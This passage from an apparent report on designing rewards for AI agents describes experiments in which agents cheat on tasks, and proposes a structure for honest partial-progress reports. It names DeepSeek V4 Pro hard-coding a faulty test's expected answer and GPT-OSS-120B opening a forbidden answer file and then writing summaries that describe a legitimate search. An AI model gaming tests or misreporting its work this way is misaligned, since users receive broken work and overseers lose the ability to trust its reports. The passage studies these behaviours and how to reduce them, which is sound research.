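### Does visible partial credit reduce cheating?

Agents may also change their behaviour when they can see how a task is scored. Researchers asked DeepSeek V4 Pro to write a function that identifies prime numbers and gave it six tests, one of which wrongly treated 7 as not prime. The agent could read the script that calculated its reward. A correct function earned 5/6 if the script gave credit for each passed test, and nothing if it gave credit only for passing all six.

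The agent cheated much more often under the all-or-nothing rule, whether or not the instructions forbade it. It cheated by writing code that returned the faulty test's expected answer. The amount of partial credit seemed to matter little. If anything, the agent cheated less when the credit was smaller, possibly because those versions had fewer tests and the faulty one looked more like a trap.

The researchers changed only the rule shown to the agent and did not train it on either reward. The result suggests that offering partial credit makes an agent less likely to cheat, but it doesn't show what training with partial credit would do. Cheating also fell, from 12.2% to 0.4%, when the agent had the honest alternative of asking the user a question.

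Grading an agent's report can lead the agent to write a false one. In another test, GPT-OSS-120B had to find a secret number from unreliable hints, but it could also open the file that contained the answer. The instructions forbade cheating and let the agent submit −1 if it could not solve the problem. When the researchers also graded the agent's summary of its method, it cheated in 50 of 89 runs, and in 46 of those it described a legitimate search in its summary. Cheating fell considerably when the researchers told the agent that a grader would review every command.

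### What should a partial result contain?

Someone who receives an unfinished audit needs to know what to rely on and where to continue. "I completed most of the audit" is little help, even if it is true. A useful report might look like this:

| Part of the report | Example |
|---|---|
| Finished work, with evidence | "I checked files 1–12. The findings and line numbers are in the attached notes." |
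| Work started but not verified | "I read file 13 but did not run its tests." |
| Work not started | "I did not open files 14–20." |
| Obstacles | "The tests for file 13 need a database password that I don't have." |
| Changes left behind | "I added a temporary test folder and have not deleted it." |
| Best next step | "Start with file 17, which handles payments." |

The first three parts should account for all 20 items, so the user can see at once if one is missing. The harness can check many of these statements against the trajectory. The recommended next step is a judgement, so the reward should not count it as a verified item.

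Writing this report takes at least one turn, so the reward should give the agent a reason to reserve one. If the agent earns credit only for items it reports, it loses 0.36 when it is cut off after finishing 12 items without a report, while using the last turn to finish another item could add only 0.03. If the harness instead gives credit for whatever it finds on the machine, as in *T1*, the agent loses nothing by working until it is cut off.

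If the harness reserves turns for the report, it should disable the other tools during those turns. The agent could also update its notes after each item, so even an unexpected cut-off would leave the user with a list of finished work.
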